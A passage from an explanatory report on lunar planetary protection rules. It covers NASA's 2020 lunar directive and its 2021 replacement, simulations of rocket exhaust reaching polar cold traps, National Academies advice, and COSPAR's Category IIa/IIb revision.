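The directive covered NASA's own missions, joint missions, commercial missions that NASA sponsored, and other missions that NASA supported, to the extent specified in their contracts. It did not cover other space agencies or companies flying without NASA. Mike Gold, by then NASA's acting head of international and interagency relations, expected it to influence them anyway, because what NASA does "has a tremendous influence on the private sector". Gold had earlier spoken at the review board's first meeting while at Maxar.

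Other speakers were more cautious. Lindy Elkins-Tanton, the planetary scientist who leads NASA's Psyche asteroid mission, said research at the lunar poles might reveal clues to the chemistry that preceded life. She wanted NASA to consider how relaxing protections could affect future discoveries. Tanja Masson-Zwaan, a space lawyer at Leiden University, said countries and other interested groups needed to be consulted before anyone assigned different categories to different parts of the Moon.

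### A rule before the study

NASA issued the directive without completing the formal study that the review board and the National Academies had recommended. In the same year it asked the National Academies to set up a standing committee on planetary protection. The committee's first task was a report on lunar contamination, which was partly to assess which regions deserved protection. The committee met in September, two months after NASA had drawn the boundaries.

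Some evidence was available by July, because COSPAR's panel had surveyed about 130 people involved in lunar exploration that spring. Roughly 40 of them were in the United States. Overall, respondents were very interested in using volatiles from the shadowed regions to study the chemistry that came before life, and about as concerned that contamination could spoil this research. A majority supported some combination of three measures: analysing the volatiles that propellants release, listing the organic materials aboard spacecraft, and setting up protected areas around shadowed regions.

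Representatives of the panel told the National Academies that these answers seemed consistent with COSPAR's existing policy. They thought there might be a case for a shorter inventory focused on the products of engines and life-support systems. People who care about lunar ice were probably more likely to answer the survey, so it is weak evidence of what lunar scientists in general wanted. But the survey gave NASA no reason to replace an organic inventory with a biological one.

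NASA's best defence is that the directive was temporary. Bridenstine said it was "not set in stone", and NASA invited comments on it. The National Academies' new committee and then COSPAR were going to review it. Lennard Fisk, COSPAR's president, told SpacePolicyOnline that NASA had kept him informed and that he looked forward to the review. SpacePolicyOnline attributed NASA's haste to how long it can take to change the international guidelines.

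Acting early had some value because mission teams need to know their requirements well before launch. In hindsight, though, NASA could have waited for its advisers, since no NASA-backed lander left for the Moon between July 2020 and September 2021.

NASA also acknowledged "incomplete knowledge of transport mechanisms on the lunar surface" and said it would change the directive if new information about lunar environments called for different categories. Pieters quoted this passage to the National Academies' committee that September. The gap in knowledge mattered because NASA had drawn its boundaries by landing site. If exhaust released at mid-latitudes can travel to the polar cold traps, a boundary at 79°S does not keep it out. The organizers of Moon Dialogs listed a similar open question about how rules for particular areas would apply to dust, or to gases in the Moon's extremely thin atmosphere.

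Pieters argued that the same uncertainty called for more caution, and that it would be wise to prevent further contamination of the polar deposits until scientists could assess their value. NASA, however, was prepared to relax the rule first and tighten it later if necessary.

NASA's approach works when mistakes are easy to correct, but nobody can remove exhaust from a cold trap once it has frozen there. NASA also didn't require Category I-L missions to record what their engines released. If researchers later found that these gases reached the poles, they would have had fewer records for working out how much came from spacecraft. NASA could have reduced this risk with little effort by still requiring the exhaust record for every landing, even if it dropped the rest of the inventory.

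### The companion directive for Mars

On the same day, NASA issued *Biological Planetary Protection for Human Missions to Mars* (2020), or Interim Directive 8715.129. Missions to Mars must meet strict limits on contamination, but people carry microbes that no one can remove. Bridenstine said that a crewed mission was "just not possible" if astronauts could bring no microbes. The directive relaxed no existing requirement for Mars, but it committed NASA to research on how to write rules for crewed missions, using experience from the International Space Station, the Moon and robotic missions to Mars. One option was to send a robotic mission to measure organic materials near the planned landing site before the crew arrived. NASA said its eventual approach would balance exploration, science, commerce and safety. NASA also wrote in the Mars directive that the Outer Space Treaty places legal requirements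 on non-governmental entities as well as on government. The National Academies noted that the lunar directive lacked this statement. The Mars directive was originally due to expire in July 2023 and outlasted its lunar counterpart. NASA did not cancel it in 2021, and wrote its 2022 technical standard to accompany it.

### The replacement in September 2021

On 24 September 2021, NASA replaced the lunar directive with NASA Procedural Requirements 8715.24, *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2021), a longer-term document due to expire in 2026. Its list of cancelled documents includes the lunar directive, whose original expiry date had passed eleven weeks earlier. NASA may have extended the directive, or may simply have been cancelling a document that had already lapsed. The list also includes NASA's interim directive of the same title (2017), which was originally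 due to expire in June 2019.

The 2021 document puts the whole Moon back in Category II, with two subcategories for landers, IIa and IIb. Categories I-L and II-L are gone. NASA took the subcategories from COSPAR, which had adopted them that June, and it left their definitions to COSPAR's policy. (NASA seems to have updated the document in a hurry. The main text still cites COSPAR's policy of August 2020, which predates the subcategories, while the reference list cites the version of June 2021.)

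Category IIb covers landings in permanently shadowed regions and around the poles, with the same latitude limits that NASA had used in 2020. Category IIa covers all other landings. Seasly and Benardini set out what each requires, and the three imaginary landers show how much of the old rule came back:

- **Mid-latitude plain:** The team had owed NASA nothing under the directive. In Category IIa it must report the organic products that the lander's propulsion system may release. It doesn't have to list solid materials, as it would have before July 2020.
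- **Apollo site:** All the Apollo sites are far from the poles, so this lander is also in Category IIa. Its team reports engine products in place of the biological inventory.
- **Polar crater:** In Category IIb the team must again file a full organic inventory, covering solid materials as well as volatiles. This is close to what COSPAR had required since 2008.

NASA restored the full organic inventory for landings at the poles and part of it for landings elsewhere. It also restored paperwork that the directive had removed for most landings. Unlike Category I missions, Category II missions must prepare a requirements document and get the planetary protection officer to agree to it. NASA also expects an implementation plan and reports before launch, after launch and at the end of the mission, though some missions may be able to file fewer documents.

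NASA also broadened its definition of forward contamination. The 2020 definition focused on biological contamination, while the 2021 text covers "terrestrial organisms, organic materials, and volatiles carried or released by spacecraft". Neither lunar subcategory lists a separate biological inventory as a requirement, although Seasly and Benardini still include biological materials in what a lunar mission should document.

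The 2021 rules are stricter than the directive for the mid-latitude and polar landers. They are looser than the rules before July 2020 for about 99% of the Moon and much the same at the poles. They keep NASA's division of the Moon by location and its latitude limits, but the exemption from all requirements lasted less than fifteen months.

The lunar directive had covered crewed missions, but the 2021 document that replaced it covers only robotic ones. NASA therefore cancelled the duty to list crew waste without replacing it in the new document. The following August, NASA (2022) published a technical standard that applies to both crewed and robotic missions, and no astronauts landed on the Moon in the meantime.

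The rapid rule changes also created work for teams already building spacecraft. Seasly and Benardini list this among the lessons of the lunar changes. They warn that a policy change can alter a mission's requirements at the last minute, which is harder to manage when NASA shares the mission with partners.

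## Whether landers contaminate the polar ice

NASA's July 2020 directive sorted missions by landing site, which protects the polar ice only if whatever a spacecraft releases stays near that site. Solid materials mostly stay there. Plastics and glues break down slowly, and the National Academies expect the gases they give off to spread only around the lander. Engine exhaust can travel much further, and since 2020 several groups have simulated how much of it reaches the poles.

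### From the engine to the cold trap

A lander descending from low lunar orbit must slow by about 1.7 kilometres per second. It starts braking while moving almost horizontally, with its engine pointing forward. Exhaust leaves a small lander's engine at nearly 3 kilometres per second, and the lander's own speed adds to that, so most of this gas is faster than the Moon's escape velocity of about 2.4 kilometres per second and doesn't return. Near the end of the descent, the lander is moving slowly with its engine pointing down, so the exhaust hits the ground. The National Academies assumed that about a quarter of the exhaust from a descent could interact with the surface.

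Pilots and flight software have some control over that share. *Lunar Cold Trap Contamination by Landing Vehicles* (2023) maps where exhaust from a descent falls and recommends that vehicles do most of their braking with the engine pointed over the horizon. They could then drop the braking engine and spare fuel, so that the lighter vehicle produces less exhaust in the last part of the descent.

A molecule that reaches the ground may stick to it. On warm, sunlit soil, heat soon frees it, and it flies in an arc to another spot because the Moon has almost no atmosphere for it to collide with. On the night side, it may stay where it lands until sunrise. Over many hops, the molecule moves across the Moon in no particular direction. Ultraviolet light breaks up some molecules along the way, and the solar wind carries off others. A molecule that lands in a cold trap near one of the poles is likely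 to stay, because the ground there is too cold to free it.

The idea that lander exhaust could contaminate the polar ice predates 2020. Researchers had measured exhaust gases at the Apollo 12 site 14 hours and 58 days after the landing. Parvathy Prem, a planetary scientist at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory who has done much of the recent modelling, reminded the National Academies' planetary protection committee of those measurements in *Understanding the Impact of Exploration on the Lunar Volatile System* (Prem, 2026).

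### What exhaust could confuse

The shadowed craters matter because they may have been collecting material for a very long time. Some have been dark for two billion years or more, at temperatures between about 40 and 110 kelvin, where water, ammonia and carbon dioxide can stay frozen if undisturbed. In what *Current Theories of Lunar Ice* (2025) calls the standard model, ice began to build up once the Moon's axis was upright enough to keep the polar craters in permanent shadow.

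The ice probably has several sources. Comets and asteroids brought some, the Moon's own volcanoes may have released more, and protons in the solar wind still make a little water by reacting with oxygen in the soil. *Exploring the lunar water cycle* estimates that early impacts contributed up to ten thousand times as much as the solar wind. Researchers hope to separate the sources by measuring isotopes, particularly the ratio of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) to ordinary hydrogen. This could also help settle where Earth's oceans came from, since geological activity has erased Earth's own record of the period of early impacts. Researchers also want to know which organic compounds arrived. The LCROSS impact of 2009 threw up ammonia, methanol, ethylene and methane along with water, and radiation may have driven further reactions in the ice, up to a metre down.

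Lander exhaust contains several of the same substances. Small landers usually burn hypergolic propellants, which ignite on contact with each other. The National Academies calculated that the exhaust of a typical hypergolic engine is about 42% nitrogen, 30% carbon dioxide and 21% water by mass. Methane makes up 0.06%, and there are traces of ammonia, formic acid and hydrogen cyanide. Larger landers burn methane or hydrogen with oxygen. Methane produces mainly carbon dioxide and water, and hydrogen produces almost only water.

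Most lander exhaust isn't organic, but it can still mislead scientists studying the ice. Water from an engine carries the isotopes of its propellants, so a geochemist who measured a mixture of exhaust and ancient ice could misjudge where the ice came from. Radiation could also turn simple molecules in the exhaust, such as carbon monoxide and ammonia, into organic compounds.

Earth contamination has already complicated the study of lunar samples. The National Academies describe amino acids in Apollo soil at concentrations of 0.2 to 42.7 parts per billion. Carbon isotopes showed that most of the glycine, one of these amino acids, came from Earth. But researchers found no link between the amount of amino acids in a sample and its distance from the Apollo 17 lander, so exhaust was probably not the main source of the contamination.

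### Simulations of water and methane

Prem, Hurley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolution of a Spacecraft-Generated Lunar Exosphere*, simulated the movement of water vapour from a 1,200-kilogram lander touching down in the Moon's far south. An Apollo lunar module without its propellant was roughly four times as heavy. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Simulations Show Lander Exhaust Could Cloud Studies of Lunar Ices* (2020), the simulated vapour spread around the whole Moon within hours. Two months later, 30% to 40% of it was still on the surface or in the exosphere, an atmosphere so thin that its molecules rarely meet. Roughly 20% of the vapour would eventually freeze near the poles.

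Prem gives the landing site as 70°S in an illustration of that work. This is about 270 kilometres north of NASA's limit at 79°S, so a real mission there would have been in the class with no planetary protection requirements. The journal published the paper on 11 August 2020, a month after NASA issued the directive.

The result depends heavily on how well water sticks to lunar soil, which nobody knows precisely. NASA's *Simulating Human-Made Temporary Atmospheres on the Moon* (2020) compares two simulations, one with strong adhesion and one with weak, and the gas clouds look different within three minutes of the engine starting. The model tracked only water, which makes up about a third of most landers' exhaust. Co-author Dana Hurley described the effect of a single landing as small and temporary, though global.

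Francisca Paiva, a physicist, and Silvio Sinibaldi, the European Space Agency's planetary protection officer, asked the same question about methane. They simulated the descent of ESA's planned Argonaut lander. According to *Moon landings could contaminate evidence about life's beginnings on Earth*, the descent began about 30 kilometres above the south pole. They followed the methane for seven lunar days, or nearly seven months, and allowed for losses to sunlight and the solar wind.

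By the end of the simulation, 42% of the methane had frozen in cold traps at the south pole and another 12% at the north pole, according to *Lunar spacecraft exhaust could obscure clues to origins of life* (2026) from the American Geophysical Union, which published the paper. The first molecules crossed from pole to pole in less than two lunar days, and Universe Today's *To Study the Moon's Ancient Ice, We First Have to Pollute It* puts the median journey at 32 Earth days. In their conference abstract, *Can spacecraft-borne contamination compromise our understanding of lunar ice chemistry?* (2025), Paiva and Sinibaldi give the total more cautiously as about 50% and write that interactions with the surface strongly affect where the methane goes.

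Universe Today took this to mean that over half the methane would reach shadowed ground wherever a lander came down. The simulation doesn't support that claim, because its lander came down at the south pole and released its exhaust right beside the southern cold traps. The 12% that reached the north is better evidence about distant landings, because those molecules had to travel from one pole to the other. A lander on the equator would be half that distance from either pole. Its exhaust would have to survive more hops over warm ground than exhaust released at a pole, but it seems very likely that some would arrive.

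The 54% figure for methane and the 20% figure for water do not show that methane is two or three times as great a problem. The two teams used different landing sites and treated the surface differently, and engines produce far less methane than water.

Other sources of gas have had less attention. According to *The Footprint of Landed Spacecraft in Lunar Vacuum*, descent engines and thrusters can release contaminants as liquid as well as gas, and a calculation of ideal combustion leaves out these droplets. *Venting and Outgassing Simulations of Pressurized Lunar Modules* (2026) covers the gas that a crewed base would add from its cabins. NASA's planetary protection office is also doing its own modelling. In *Office of Planetary Protection Update*, Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026) list work on venting, engine plumes and how long organic molecules stay at a landing site. They also name a Monte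 Carlo model by Raphael Alves Hailer of how contaminants travel to shadowed regions and settle there. It follows large numbers of simulated molecules and draws the outcome of each hop at random. They presented no results from this model.

### A worked example

A percentage trapped says little without the mass of exhaust and the area over which it spreads. The average deposit is

*exhaust reaching the surface × fraction trapped ÷ area of cold trap*

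The National Academies' committee published the inputs for two landers in December 2020. The first has a landed mass of 1 tonne and burns hypergolic propellants, like many of the robotic landers then in preparation. The second has a landed mass of 100 tonnes, burns methane and oxygen, and could carry people. To get an upper limit, the committee assumed that every exhaust molecule ended up in a shadowed region. The table uses the same inputs for water but assumes that 20% of the water ends up there, as Prem and colleagues' simulation suggests.

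| Step | Small lander | Very large lander |
|---|---|---|
| Landed mass | 1 tonne | 100 tonnes |
| Exhaust that may reach the surface | 160 kg | 12,800 kg |
| Water in that exhaust | 34 kg (21%) | 5,800 kg (45%) |
| Water trapped, at 20% | 6.7 kg | 1,150 kg |
| Spread over 17,000 km² of shadowed ground | 0.4 micrograms per m² | 68 micrograms per m² |

Even the large lander's water would not cover the ground one molecule deep. The total area of the cold traps is uncertain, and some researchers estimate that very small ones bring it to about 40,000 square kilometres. Spread over that area, both deposits would be less than half as thick.

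Whether the deposit matters depends on what it lands on. The National Academies compared exhaust with the water LCROSS found, which made up 5.6% of the excavated material by weight. At that concentration, a scoop one metre square and half a centimetre deep would hold about 420 grams of water. The large lander's 68 micrograms is about one part in six million of that, and the small lander's deposit is about one part in a billion, both too little for any instrument to detect.

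But LCROSS dug its material out of the ground, and water may be much scarcer on the surface. Prem cites an estimate that only about 60 tonnes of natural frost lie on shadowed ground near the south pole. On the figures in the table, about fifty landings by the large vehicle would deposit that much. Prem and colleagues estimated in 2025 that future missions might add between 36 and 148 tonnes of water to the southern shadowed regions, or from about half to more than twice the amount of natural frost. Prem stresses that this estimate depends on assumptions about the number of missions, the exhaust they release and the share that migrates. Still, a flight programme on the scale that agencies and companies have discussed could substantially change the surface frost while leaving the buried ice almost unchanged.

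By the same method, methane contamination looks less alarming than it did in the headlines. The small lander's 160 kilograms of exhaust would contain about 100 grams of methane. If 54% of that froze at the poles, a little over 50 grams would be spread over thousands of square kilometres. Methane needs colder ground than water to stay frozen, so it would collect in a smaller area and at a higher concentration. Even if that area were a thousand times smaller, its top half-centimetre of soil would still hold about a million times more natural methane than the lander's exhaust would add, assuming the soil resembles the LCROSS material.

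The large lander burns methane, but the committee calculated that combustion would leave less than one part in ten billion, or under 2 milligrams in all. This assumes pure propellant and an engine running as designed. The Apollo landers vented leftover descent propellant after touchdown. If a methane-fuelled lander did the same, venting a single kilogram would release about ten times as much methane as the small lander's exhaust contains.

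Exhaust may also fall unevenly, which the averages don't show. A vehicle landing on a crater rim would leave much more exhaust in that crater than in one on the other side of the Moon. Prem has simulated such a landing at Shackleton, a crater at the south pole, and she cites work by Farrell and colleagues (2024) in which heavy polar landings could change the distribution of frost enough for instruments to detect. The National Academies' committee did not model landings inside shadowed regions. It also left out the fuel that a vehicle burns to take off again, which it estimated to be somewhat less than the landing fuel but of the same order of magnitude.

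### What the National Academies advised

NASA asked the committee how human activity might affect volatiles at the poles, what scientific value there was in protecting the Moon from organic and biological contamination, and which regions deserved protection. The committee concentrated on rocket exhaust because it was likely to be the largest source of contamination and the easiest to model. The committee reported in December, five months after NASA's directive took effect.

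The committee found that the poles and their shadowed craters had significant potential for studying the chemistry that preceded life. It thought some surface contamination was likely everywhere on the Moon, but that the risk to buried deposits was low. Water diffuses very slowly through such cold ground, and small impacts take about 80,000 years to turn over the top few centimetres. Many of the experts it consulted expected the most valuable material to lie below the surface.

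Universe Today objects that methane could seep into porous ice and that constant small impacts would stir new material into old. Both could happen eventually, but by the committee's figures they take tens of thousands of years, and researchers expect to sample the ice within decades. A dirty drill is a more immediate danger because it can carry surface material down in an afternoon. The committee thought contamination from sampling equipment might be a greater risk than earlier landings, and pointed to the methods scientists use to reach lakes beneath the Antarctic ice. Sinibaldi wants to study whether exhaust settles on top and leaves the ice underneath clean.

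The committee's estimates suggested "a small level of likely contamination", but the committee would not call that level harmless. It had not had time to examine what future instruments would measure or how sensitive they would be, so it could not say how much exhaust would spoil a result. Nobody had sampled the shadowed regions on the ground. Lunar scientists also had not agreed on which questions to answer there first. The National Academies made this lack of agreement their final finding, since protecting research requires knowing which research to protect.

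The National Academies replied that a credible answer about which parts of the Moon warranted protection was "not feasible" until someone had done those studies. NASA had already drawn its own boundaries in July.

The committee advised caution, and said a conservative approach would be to keep following COSPAR's existing guidance, including the organic inventory, until the first missions had examined the polar deposits on site. It noted that planetary protection standards had traditionally been relaxed only when enough new understanding and scientific agreement supported the change. COSPAR's guidance treated solid materials and exhaust alike, although solids stay local and exhaust can cross the Moon in hours. The committee was also open to a narrower requirement, and passed on the COSPAR panel's suggestion of a shorter inventory.

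It also suggested measures that would be more useful than a list. Mission teams could model their emissions before launch and record the chemical signature of their exhaust, including the isotopes in their propellant. They could also fit landers with witness plates, small clean surfaces that collect whatever settles on them, so that researchers would know what had fallen and when.

The committee advised NASA to keep records of exhaust even though it calculated that the exhaust would be hard to detect in a sample. Keeping records takes little effort, and the calculation assumed an even spread, ideal engines and a few small landers. If any of those assumptions is wrong, researchers will want to know what each spacecraft released, perhaps decades later and with much better instruments. Prem compares this to Apollo samples that NASA kept sealed for about fifty years so that later scientists could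 study them with newer tools.

### Microbes in shadowed craters

The directive's only inventory was of biological material, so it matters whether microbes threaten polar science. The committee firmly concluded that they do not.

Its main quantitative evidence was a 2019 model by Schuerger and colleagues, which estimates how fast ultraviolet light, vacuum, heat and radiation kill microbes on a lander. Biologists measure this in log reductions. One log reduction leaves a tenth of the cells alive, and two leave a hundredth. For the outside of a spacecraft, the model gave 2,479 log reductions per lunar day at the equator and 1,163 at latitudes above 60°. Either rate is enough to kill far more cells than any spacecraft carries, so the outer surfaces of every lander should have been free of living microbes by 2019.

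Microbes deep inside a lander die much more slowly. In the most sheltered places, the model estimated that the population falls by only 0.02 logs per lunar day, meaning that fewer than one cell in twenty dies. Even so, it predicted at most ten survivors in the deep interior of each lander by 2030, except for China's Chang'e lander with its Yutu rover, for which it predicted about 129,000.

These figures apply less to the permanently shadowed craters, because much of the killing depends on sunlight, either directly through ultraviolet light or indirectly through heat, and the crater floors get neither. Cold also preserves cells, and although the National Academies called it an open question whether bacteria, fungi and their viruses could stay viable there for tens of millions of years, they considered it theoretically feasible. A microbe in a shadowed crater might therefore survive far longer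 than one on a sunlit plain.

A dormant cell that survives on the Moon still can't multiply or spread without liquid water, and the Moon has no native life for it to harm. It would stay on or near the surface, because nothing on the Moon would carry it deeper on any relevant timescale. If it turned up in a sample, researchers could identify it by comparing it with organisms on Earth. This argument supports the committee's conclusion better than the survival model does, because it doesn't depend on how quickly microbes die.

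One complication is that large impacts on Earth may have thrown rocks carrying microbes to the Moon, and some of the microbes' remains could lie in the polar ice. Finding them would be a remarkable discovery, and modern contamination could make them harder to recognize. The committee thought sterile sampling would be enough protection, which is probably right for buried layers. It therefore judged the biological inventory for robotic missions to be "not scientifically justified". It made an exception for organisms put aboard on purpose, such as the tardigrades on Beresheet, because these may far outnumber the accidental contaminants that the model covers. NASA now agrees on the main point. Benardini and colleagues state that missions need not report biological cleanliness for the Moon.

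### Whether the relaxation was sound

For landings away from the poles, the evidence supports removing most of the requirements that NASA dropped in July 2020. Microbes on a dry plain pose no threat to the ice. The solid materials in a mid-latitude lander release gas slowly, and most of it stays near the lander, so a list of the lander's plastics would be of little use to someone studying a crater thousands of kilometres away. Paiva wants to investigate whether paint and rubber pose a risk, and her results could weaken this judgement, but nobody has yet shown that these materials do.

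Dropping the record of exhaust was a mistake, because the simulations show that exhaust gas spreads well beyond the landing site. The case for exempting 99% of the Moon from all requirements assumed that contamination stays roughly where a spacecraft lands. Prem adds that the reason for protecting more of the south than the north is not entirely clear, that some shadowed regions are too warm to trap volatile substances, and that the direction an engine points matters as well as the spacecraft's position.

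In July 2020, NASA had a reason to keep the one part of the inventory that dealt with transport. The Apollo 12 measurements were already more than fifty years old, and NASA had acknowledged in the directive that it was uncertain about transport. It could say that it lacked the other results, since the simulation of water appeared in August and the National Academies' report in December.

The mistake was probably harmless in practice. No NASA-backed lander left for the Moon while the directive was due to be in force, and the exhaust from a small lander would be barely detectable in the ice. The old rule would not have kept any exhaust out of the cold traps either. Exhaust records become useful as the deposits add up. A researcher who finds unexpected water in polar frost in the 2040s will need to know how much exhaust decades of landings released, what it was made of and where it was released.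 Most of those landings may have been far from the poles. In March 2026, Prem therefore advised collecting and sharing landing trajectories and exhaust characteristics, including data on inorganic gases, which researchers can use to trace where the rest of the exhaust went.

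## COSPAR's lunar categories since 2021

COSPAR began reconsidering its lunar rules before NASA issued its directive, but took longer to change them. Its Panel on Planetary Protection discussed the Moon in December 2019, surveyed people involved in lunar exploration the following spring, and recommended a revision in May 2021. By then the National Academies had published their report on lunar volatiles, and researchers had simulated the spread of a lander's exhaust.

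### From the survey to the decision

In *Briefing and updates from the COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection*, Coustenis, Hedman and Doran (2024) describe how the panel they lead reached its decision. Athena Coustenis, a planetary scientist at the Paris Observatory, chairs the panel. Her deputies are Niklas Hedman, a specialist in space law, and Peter Doran, who studies water in extreme environments. The three say the survey arose from discussions within the panel and advice from the European Space Agency's planetary protection working group.

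Respondents seemed to worry most about propellant, and the panel concluded that an organic inventory seemed to be a "necessary and sufficient" response. The survey supports "necessary" better than "sufficient", because respondents also favoured other measures. These included protected areas around the shadowed regions, which the panel's leaders mention only as "interesting ideas".

In its July 2021 announcement, COSPAR also lists submissions from the European working group and from the Lunar Exploration Analysis Group, a forum through which lunar scientists and engineers advise NASA, but does not explain what either group recommended. The influence of the National Academies is easier to trace, because the panel's leaders say that the panel agreed with the Academies' findings and based the new policy on them.

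In line with the National Academies' findings on microbes and exhaust, COSPAR's panel asked for no biological inventory for lunar missions but still asked for a record of engine products for every landing.

The National Academies' committee gave less support for relaxing the rule. It considered keeping COSPAR's existing guidance the conservative course. It was open to a shorter inventory, but the panel's representatives had proposed that idea, so the panel was partly relying on a report that repeated the panel's own proposal.

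The committee also gave little support for the polar category's latitude limits of 79°S and 86°N. Those limits came from NASA's July 2020 directive, and the committee had declined, without further study, to say which regions warranted protection. COSPAR nevertheless cites the committee's report in support of the category, and in its 2026 edition the citation comes directly after the limits.

The panel settled its recommendation at an online meeting on 18 May 2021. COSPAR's Bureau, its executive body, approved the new policy on 3 June.

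### Categories II, IIa and IIb

COSPAR (2021) kept all lunar missions in Category II and divided them into three classes:

- Category II, with no letter, covers orbiters and flybys. Their teams file the ordinary planetary protection documents but no organic inventory.
- Category IIa covers missions to the surface "whose nominal mission profile does not access areas defined in Category IIb". Their teams file the documents and an inventory limited to organic products that the propulsion system may release into the lunar environment.
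- Category IIb covers missions to the surface whose nominal profile accesses permanently shadowed regions and the lunar poles, "in particular latitudes south of 79S and north of 86N". Their teams file the documents and a full organic inventory.

The documents are the short plan and reports that Category II already required. A full inventory covers solid materials as well as the organic products a spacecraft may release. The team must give the type and quantity of each main chemical constituent, and a combined quantity for the minor ones.

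COSPAR categorizes a mission by its "nominal mission profile", meaning what the mission is planned to do. A lander bound for a mid-latitude plain therefore belongs in Category IIa even if it goes astray and crashes into a polar crater. Researchers would then have no list of the lander's solid materials, although such a list would be more useful there than almost anywhere else on the Moon.

The wording of Category IIb was also ambiguous. A team heading for a shadowed crater at 75°S could have argued that the category applied only within its latitude limits, which excluded the crater. COSPAR clarified this in its 2024 edition with a note that the category covers all permanently shadowed regions, whatever their latitude. It also covers sunlit ground within the latitude limits.

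The table sets COSPAR's old and new policies beside NASA's directive.

| Landing site | COSPAR before June 2021 | NASA's directive of July 2020 | COSPAR since June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the Moon | Category II documents and a full organic inventory | Nothing | Category IIa: documents and a list of organic engine products |
| Apollo and other historic sites outside the polar zones | The same | An inventory of biological materials | The same as for most of the Moon |
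| Shadowed ground outside the latitude limits | The same | Nothing | Category IIb: documents and a full organic inventory (explicitly at any latitude since 2024) |
| South of 79°S or north of 86°N | The same | An inventory of biological materials | Category IIb: documents and a full organic inventory |

COSPAR called the revision a "net relaxation" for almost all of the lunar surface, which is accurate relative to its own earlier rule. But the new policy was stricter than NASA's directive nearly everywhere, because COSPAR kept the whole Moon in Category II, while NASA had moved most of it to a class with no requirements.

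COSPAR required some record of every landing because volatile compounds released in one place could migrate and freeze in the shadowed regions. But Category IIa missions had to list only the organic compounds in their exhaust. Most of a small lander's exhaust is nitrogen, carbon dioxide and water, which chemists do not normally class as organic. A team could therefore comply by reporting the methane and a few trace compounds while leaving out the water, which matters most to research on where the polar ice came from.

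### Landings near the south pole

The southern limit is about 330 kilometres from the pole, and the northern limit is only about 120 kilometres from the pole. A crewed landing near the south pole, the target of NASA's Artemis programme, will therefore be in Category IIb whether the site is a shadowed crater or a sunlit ridge.

The panel's leaders compare several landing sites with these zones. The American commercial lander Odysseus landed at 80.1°S, inside the southern zone. India's Chandrayaan-3 landed at 69.4°S, roughly 290 kilometres outside it, and China's Chang'e 3, 4, 5 and 6 all landed at middle latitudes. Teams that want to work on the polar ice gained almost nothing from COSPAR's relaxation, since they still have to file roughly what COSPAR had asked for since 2008.

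*In-situ Optimized Substrate Witness Plates* (2023) criticizes Category IIb for requiring missions to record their full organic inventory but not to make any effort to reduce contamination. A crew could vent gas beside a shadowed crater and still comply, as long as its agency listed the gas. COSPAR stressed that neither the old policy nor the new one prevented a landing anywhere on the Moon.

### Who sits on the panel

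COSPAR reorganized the panel in 2018 and formalized its membership. According to Coustenis, Hedman and colleagues (2023), in *Planetary protection*, the Bureau appoints the panel's leaders and members, and the terms of reference call for a balance between space agencies and scientists.

*COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection Meeting 2023 #2* (Coustenis, Hedman and Doran, 2023) lists the panel's members as of December 2023. There were a chair, two vice-chairs, 12 agency representatives and nine scientific experts. The agency representatives came one each from the European Space Agency, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. By the end of 2024 there were 11 scientific experts.

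Space agencies held half of the 24 ordinary seats on COSPAR's planetary protection panel, and several of these agencies were planning to land on the Moon. Not all of the experts were independent of the space programmes either. Kanyan Xu, a microbiologist, worked at the Chinese Academy of Space Technology, which builds spacecraft. But NASA had only one representative, so it could not get a looser rule through the panel by itself.

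Companies can attend the panel's open sessions, and COSPAR's Committee on Industrial Relations has an ex officio seat, as do the National Academies and the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs. In December 2023 the industry committee's representative was Michael Gold, who had spoken for NASA when it announced the lunar directive. His two roles show that the same small group of people moves between the bodies that write these rules, but his seat in 2023 is not evidence that he influenced the 2021 decision. Industry still had a much smaller formal role on the panel than on NASA's review board.

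The panel cannot change the policy by itself. Under the 2017 version, according to the National Academies, COSPAR's scientific commissions for planetary research and life sciences helped prepare an update, along with scientific unions and individual scientists. Once they reached a consensus, the panel drafted the text and sent it to the Bureau and COSPAR's Council for approval. In the current edition, COSPAR describes a shorter process in which outside groups or a subcommittee of the panel review the research, the panel makes a recommendation, and the Bureau and Council validate it.

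The last step, approval by the Bureau, is quick. It came 16 days after the panel's recommendation for the lunar revision, 19 days for the 2024 edition and 32 days for the one that followed. That is enough time to check a recommendation but hardly enough to reexamine the science behind it, so the panel seems to make the real decision.

### Whether COSPAR ratified NASA's change

COSPAR arguably found a measured compromise. It consulted people in the field and waited for the National Academies' report. It then dropped the requirement to list solid materials for landings where they were unlikely to affect the ice, and kept it where researchers hope to take samples. It also corrected NASA's odd decision to have polar lander missions report on microbes but not on plastics or exhaust.

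In September 2021, NASA replaced its own two classes with COSPAR's, giving up its exemption for most of the Moon. This is the strongest evidence that COSPAR did more than follow NASA, because NASA would have had no reason to give up the exemption if COSPAR had simply ratified its decision.

Less than a year after NASA's directive, COSPAR adopted the agency's division of the Moon, including its exact latitudes, although nobody had completed the studies that the National Academies considered necessary.

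NASA's directive also gave COSPAR's panel a reason to compromise, even if the evidence did not require it, because COSPAR cannot make agencies follow its standard. If the panel had insisted on a full inventory for every landing, NASA might have kept its own looser rule, and other agencies could have followed NASA.

COSPAR's president, Lennard Fisk, gave this suspicion some support when he described the wider effort to update the policy as "relaxing requirements" while staying consistent with the latest evidence. He also said an update for Mars would follow the one for the Moon. Elsewhere in the same announcement, COSPAR said the panel had not yet reviewed the Mars policy or decided whether it needed to change.

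COSPAR's panel had taken up the lunar rules and carried out its survey before NASA acted. The idea of treating the poles separately was older still. COSPAR had moved the Moon to Category II in 2008 because of the polar ice, and a division between the poles and the rest of the Moon follows from that reason, whoever proposed the exact line.

The second is the panel's later record on Mars. In 2021 the National Academies suggested that looser limits on microbes could be appropriate for some landers, such as those that stay out of the subsurface. A subcommittee of the panel reviewed the report and found too little new evidence and too little agreement among scientists to accept one of its central claims, that Earth organisms were highly unlikely to survive and grow on the Martian surface. The panel asked for more data and left the limits in place, so it was evidently able to resist a relaxation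 proposed by a respected American body.

COSPAR accepted NASA's boundary but rejected its exemption. The exemption mattered more, because exhaust can cross the boundary, so "ratified" overstates what COSPAR did. The compromise would have been better if COSPAR had asked Category IIa missions to report all their exhaust, not only the organic part.

### Reserves, and what an inventory can do

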